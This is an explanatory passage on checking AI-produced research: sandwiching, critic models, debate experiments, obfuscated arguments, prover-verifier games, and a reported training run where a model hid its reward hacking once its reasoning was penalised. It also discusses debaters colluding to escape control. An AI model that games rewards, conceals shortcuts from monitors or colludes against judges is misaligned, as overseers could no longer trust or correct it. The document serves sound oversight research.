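Another proposal is to condense a large body of research into a few new studies. One agent would carry out these studies, aiming to capture as much as possible of the original findings. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. More accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. People would have fewer papers to check and fewer connections to consider. However, a summary could score perfectly by preserving a mistake that ran through all the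 originals, so this method would make the research easier to inspect without showing that it was right.

In the most direct test of review, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. Researchers could then see which errors the second team missed and which ways of reviewing worked best. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them about the faults; if they missed fairly simple flaws, there would be little reason to expect them to catch complicated ones. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as it stands, but that a similar one might.

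Errors that a team plants may be easier to find than ones nobody knows about, so a high detection rate would be only modestly reassuring. A low rate would be more informative, because it would show that reviewers miss even errors people understand.

Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely their scenario is or conclude that people should abandon automation. Resolution is investing heavily in automation, partly because its founders hope that proofs will help them tell real progress from apparent progress. But the founders say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AIs involved aren't scheming.

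## Experiments in which AI helps people check AI

Other AI systems might help reviewers judge AI research that they can't judge unaided. Researchers have tried several kinds of help since 2018, mostly on questions far simpler than whether a model is safe to deploy.

### Judges who don't know the answer

To test whether AI helps people check AI, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. The judges might be laypeople assessing medical advice, while doctors supply the correct answers. Ajeya Cotra named this design "sandwiching" in 2021, because the AI system sits between people who know less than it and experts who know more. In another version, the judges answer questions about a story that they can't read but the AI systems can quote from.

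Experimenters usually compare the judges' accuracy with and without help. They should also compare the accuracy with help to the score a judge would get by trusting the AI every time. Suppose an AI system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A judge who accepts every answer scores 90. A judge who overrules 12 answers beats that score only if those 12 include at least seven of the AI's ten wrong answers.

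*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI they knew to be usually but not always right. Giving them useful help was hard, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

### Critics that find bugs and invent them

A critic is a model that points out faults in another model's work. OpenAI tested one called CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). CriticGPT is long out of date, but the experiment shows how to measure a critic's false alarms as well as the real faults it finds.

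Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The critic quoted lines of the code and commented on each. Contractors then rated the critiques, recording whether each one covered the serious problems, described bugs that weren't there, or included trivial complaints. OpenAI used such ratings to train the critic.

Contractors preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on code containing mistakes ChatGPT had made. But the critic also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Making the critic list more problems caught more real bugs but also produced more false alarms.

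A programmer can often dismiss a critic's false alarm in a few minutes by running the code. A false alarm about a safety argument could take a week to dismiss, and a reviewer who has wasted several weeks this way may start to ignore the critic.

### Two models and a judge

Debate adds a second model that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question over several rounds, and a judge reads the arguments and picks a winner. If developers use debate for training, the winner gets the reward. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because refuting any one part of a false story is enough to expose it.

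Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. They assign the model the right answer on half of the questions and a wrong answer on the rest, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

The early results depended heavily on what the judges could see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judges couldn't. People who read the debates answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for people who had only the questions. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. These are large gains, but the debaters' advantage was that they had the text. A person supervising a superhuman researcher may have all the same documents and still not understand them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,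 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that when judges can see everything the debaters see, debate has not consistently beaten letting the judges answer by themselves.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments without hidden documents. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. People chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. By design, about half of them began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

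Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change.

The gain from debate is probably real, but more than half of it only raised accuracy from below chance to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If that is the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the final accuracy is about 47 to 67 percent, so people may have ended up no better than chance.

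The researchers also tested whether people had learned something about the topic or only about the statement they were shown. For example, some participants read a debate about American policy towards supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answered a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. The reported p-value is 1.0, so this result is no evidence that the benefit transfers, though Carro and colleagues say it does.

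Combining several people's judgments of the same debate in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 percent for individuals to 65.3 percent. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar AI judges, minorities that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer adopted the right one. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. A jury of ten copies of one model could therefore be less accurate than a jury of a few different models.

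An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people and consultancy didn't. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 percent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. So in two studies with different questions, people benefited somewhat from hearing both sides, but not from hearing one persuasive adviser. This matters because a single AI explaining its own research is much closer to consultancy than to debate.

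### AI judges

People can judge only a tiny share of the answers a model gives during training, so developers would want AI to judge most of them. The evidence for AI judges is less consistent. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for real people. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19, so the AI judges may have been able to answer many of the questions without debate.

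Carro and colleagues instead measured how much debate changed each judge's accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the drop could be due to chance. In most settings, AI judges gained much less than people did. Part of the reason may be that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, as Elasky and colleagues found in 2026. People supervising superhuman systems would at least be in that situation.

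A bigger advantage for the debaters can also make oversight less reliable, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to score a stronger model's answers, cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the model being overseen, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as that model grew stronger.

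Training models to win debates has also had mixed effects. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI as the judge improved a model's mathematics, but the debaters also learned tricks that worked on that judge. In another experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking than training on an AI's ratings alone.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

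The best-known failure of debate came from experiments with people, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours. Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, had people argue over the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the physics. Her team found ways for dishonest debaters to win, changed the rules to stop them, and tried again, until they found a dishonest strategy they couldn't stop.

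The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake, and neither debater knew where it was. The honest debater could say only that something must be wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who had found a flaw would point to it.

Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to examine ten. If the honest debater doesn't know which step is wrong, it can do no better than pick steps at random, and there is a 90 percent chance that all ten will be correct. The judge will then reasonably side with the dishonest debater. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments also threaten other kinds of scalable oversight, because a model can be good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it.

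Irving says there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. Theorists have proposed forms of debate that limit the problem under certain assumptions. One assumption Irving considers important is that the first debater knows how to answer correctly when challenged on its claims. A research agent that has a correct hunch but can't defend each step wouldn't meet this condition. Irving also thinks later experiments have been too small, or too weak in other ways, to detect obfuscated arguments, so their absence from recent results is not very reassuring. He wants more studies with people and more datasets designed to contain such arguments.

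### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Developers can train a model to write work that is easier to judge, instead of giving the judge more help. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. They trained a larger model, the prover, to convince a small model, the verifier.

The verifier first learned to predict whether a solution was correct, using problems with known answers. The researchers then trained two kinds of prover. The "helpful" kind earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" kind earned a reward for incorrect solutions that it accepted. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the ones that had fooled it, and the cycle repeated.

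Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover was not trained on human judgements. This is useful for anyone hoping to train research agents to write checkable papers, since small models are far cheaper than human reviewers.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Companies might accept this loss of accuracy in safety research but still resist it in the products they sell.

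People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, so learning to deceive the small verifier also taught the model to deceive people. The helpful and sneaky provers differed only in whether the reward required a correct answer, which the researchers could check because they had the answers. In research on an open question, without known answers, developers could reward only the verifier's approval, which both provers learned to win.

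### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, describes the effect of accidentally penalising a model's written reasoning, as well as its answers, for reward hacking. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage.

During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. Someone who monitored only the words would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

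If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the model would have taken 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Training could easily produce this result. Suppose a model writes that it will copy the expected output into the program, then does so and passes the tests. A penalty triggered by the sentence makes both the sentence and the shortcut less likely next time. But if the model drops only the sentence, it avoids the penalty and keeps the reward for passing, which it would lose by giving up the shortcut. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it.

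*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Such a policy protects the reasoning only from direct pressure, and some models can also control what they write in it when told to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

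The same thing could happen to research papers. The logs of Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents recorded failed experiments, which helped people see what the agents had done. If reviewers started rejecting papers with many failures in the logs, agents could learn to run better experiments, but it would be easier to learn to keep shorter logs. A laboratory could avoid this by using some records only to investigate, never to reward agents.

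### From 600 words to a body of research

The judges in Carro's experiment read at most 600 words and chose between two statements, one of which was true. Someone assessing whether a new model is scheming has to estimate a probability, and may have thousands of papers to consider. The papers also depend on one another, and none of these methods yet handles correlated evidence. A debate might settle whether one experiment had an adequate control group, but the judge would still need to know how much that experiment matters to the overall estimate.

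Longer debates might cover more of the evidence, but models aren't good at them. Irving says their accuracy falls after a couple of exchanges, while people can argue for hours over dozens or even hundreds of points. He takes this as a sign that current experiments don't yet involve the kind of debate superintelligent systems would have.

Most experiments also recruit judges who know little about the subject. Alignment researchers reviewing alignment research would know far more, which should help them follow a technical argument. But they would also have firmer opinions, and some would be judging an approach they had spent years on, whereas Carro's participants had to revise beliefs about aircraft.

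*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on actual AI safety research in which debate was little or no better than a single AI judge at telling sound work from sabotaged work.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving spent 90 minutes discussing these problems on stage with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that building superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they thought the other would reject, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky went first and said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement.

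Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI development should already have slowed down, and that nobody can currently prove, even for a simplified mathematical model, that any of the methods laboratories use now will keep working as AI gets stronger. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether people can fix this in time.

Yudkowsky's most direct argument against debate appears in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He expects that sufficiently intelligent systems could work out how the others reason and then coordinate with them, so setting them against each other would stop working. In a debate, one side's reward is the other's loss, but the debaters could still have reason to cooperate if they cared about something besides the reward. For example, two copies of a model that both wanted to escape human control could each prefer that the judge never learn this, whichever of them won.

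Irving's argument depends on finding such failures early. Barnes's team discovered obfuscated arguments by watching people argue about physics, long before models could debate at that level. Researchers could look for other obstacles in the same way, or in mathematical models of systems that don't exist yet, then work out which training methods still work despite them. Irving also thinks a model that is already close to good behaviour might help keep its successors close to it, though he doesn't claim that today's models are close enough. The history of obfuscated arguments only partly supports his argument, since researchers found the obstacle early but still haven't removed it.

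Irving has said he would count as progress a proof or small experiment in which one method overcomes a known obstacle and another fails, so that laboratories know which to scale up. He would also value negative results, because a clear demonstration that none of the available methods can overcome an obstacle could persuade companies to change course or governments to coordinate a slowdown. He expects the methods that work may be slower and more expensive, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, which companies in a race would find hard to accept.

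Yudkowsky's claim is harder to test in advance, because it concerns systems much more capable than any researchers can study. If current models failed to cooperate against a judge when they had a reason to, he could reply that they aren't yet smart enough, though success would be strong evidence for his view. A proof that honest answers win even when the debaters can coordinate would be stronger evidence against his claim than any number of experiments on current models, provided its assumptions held for real systems, which people would have to judge.
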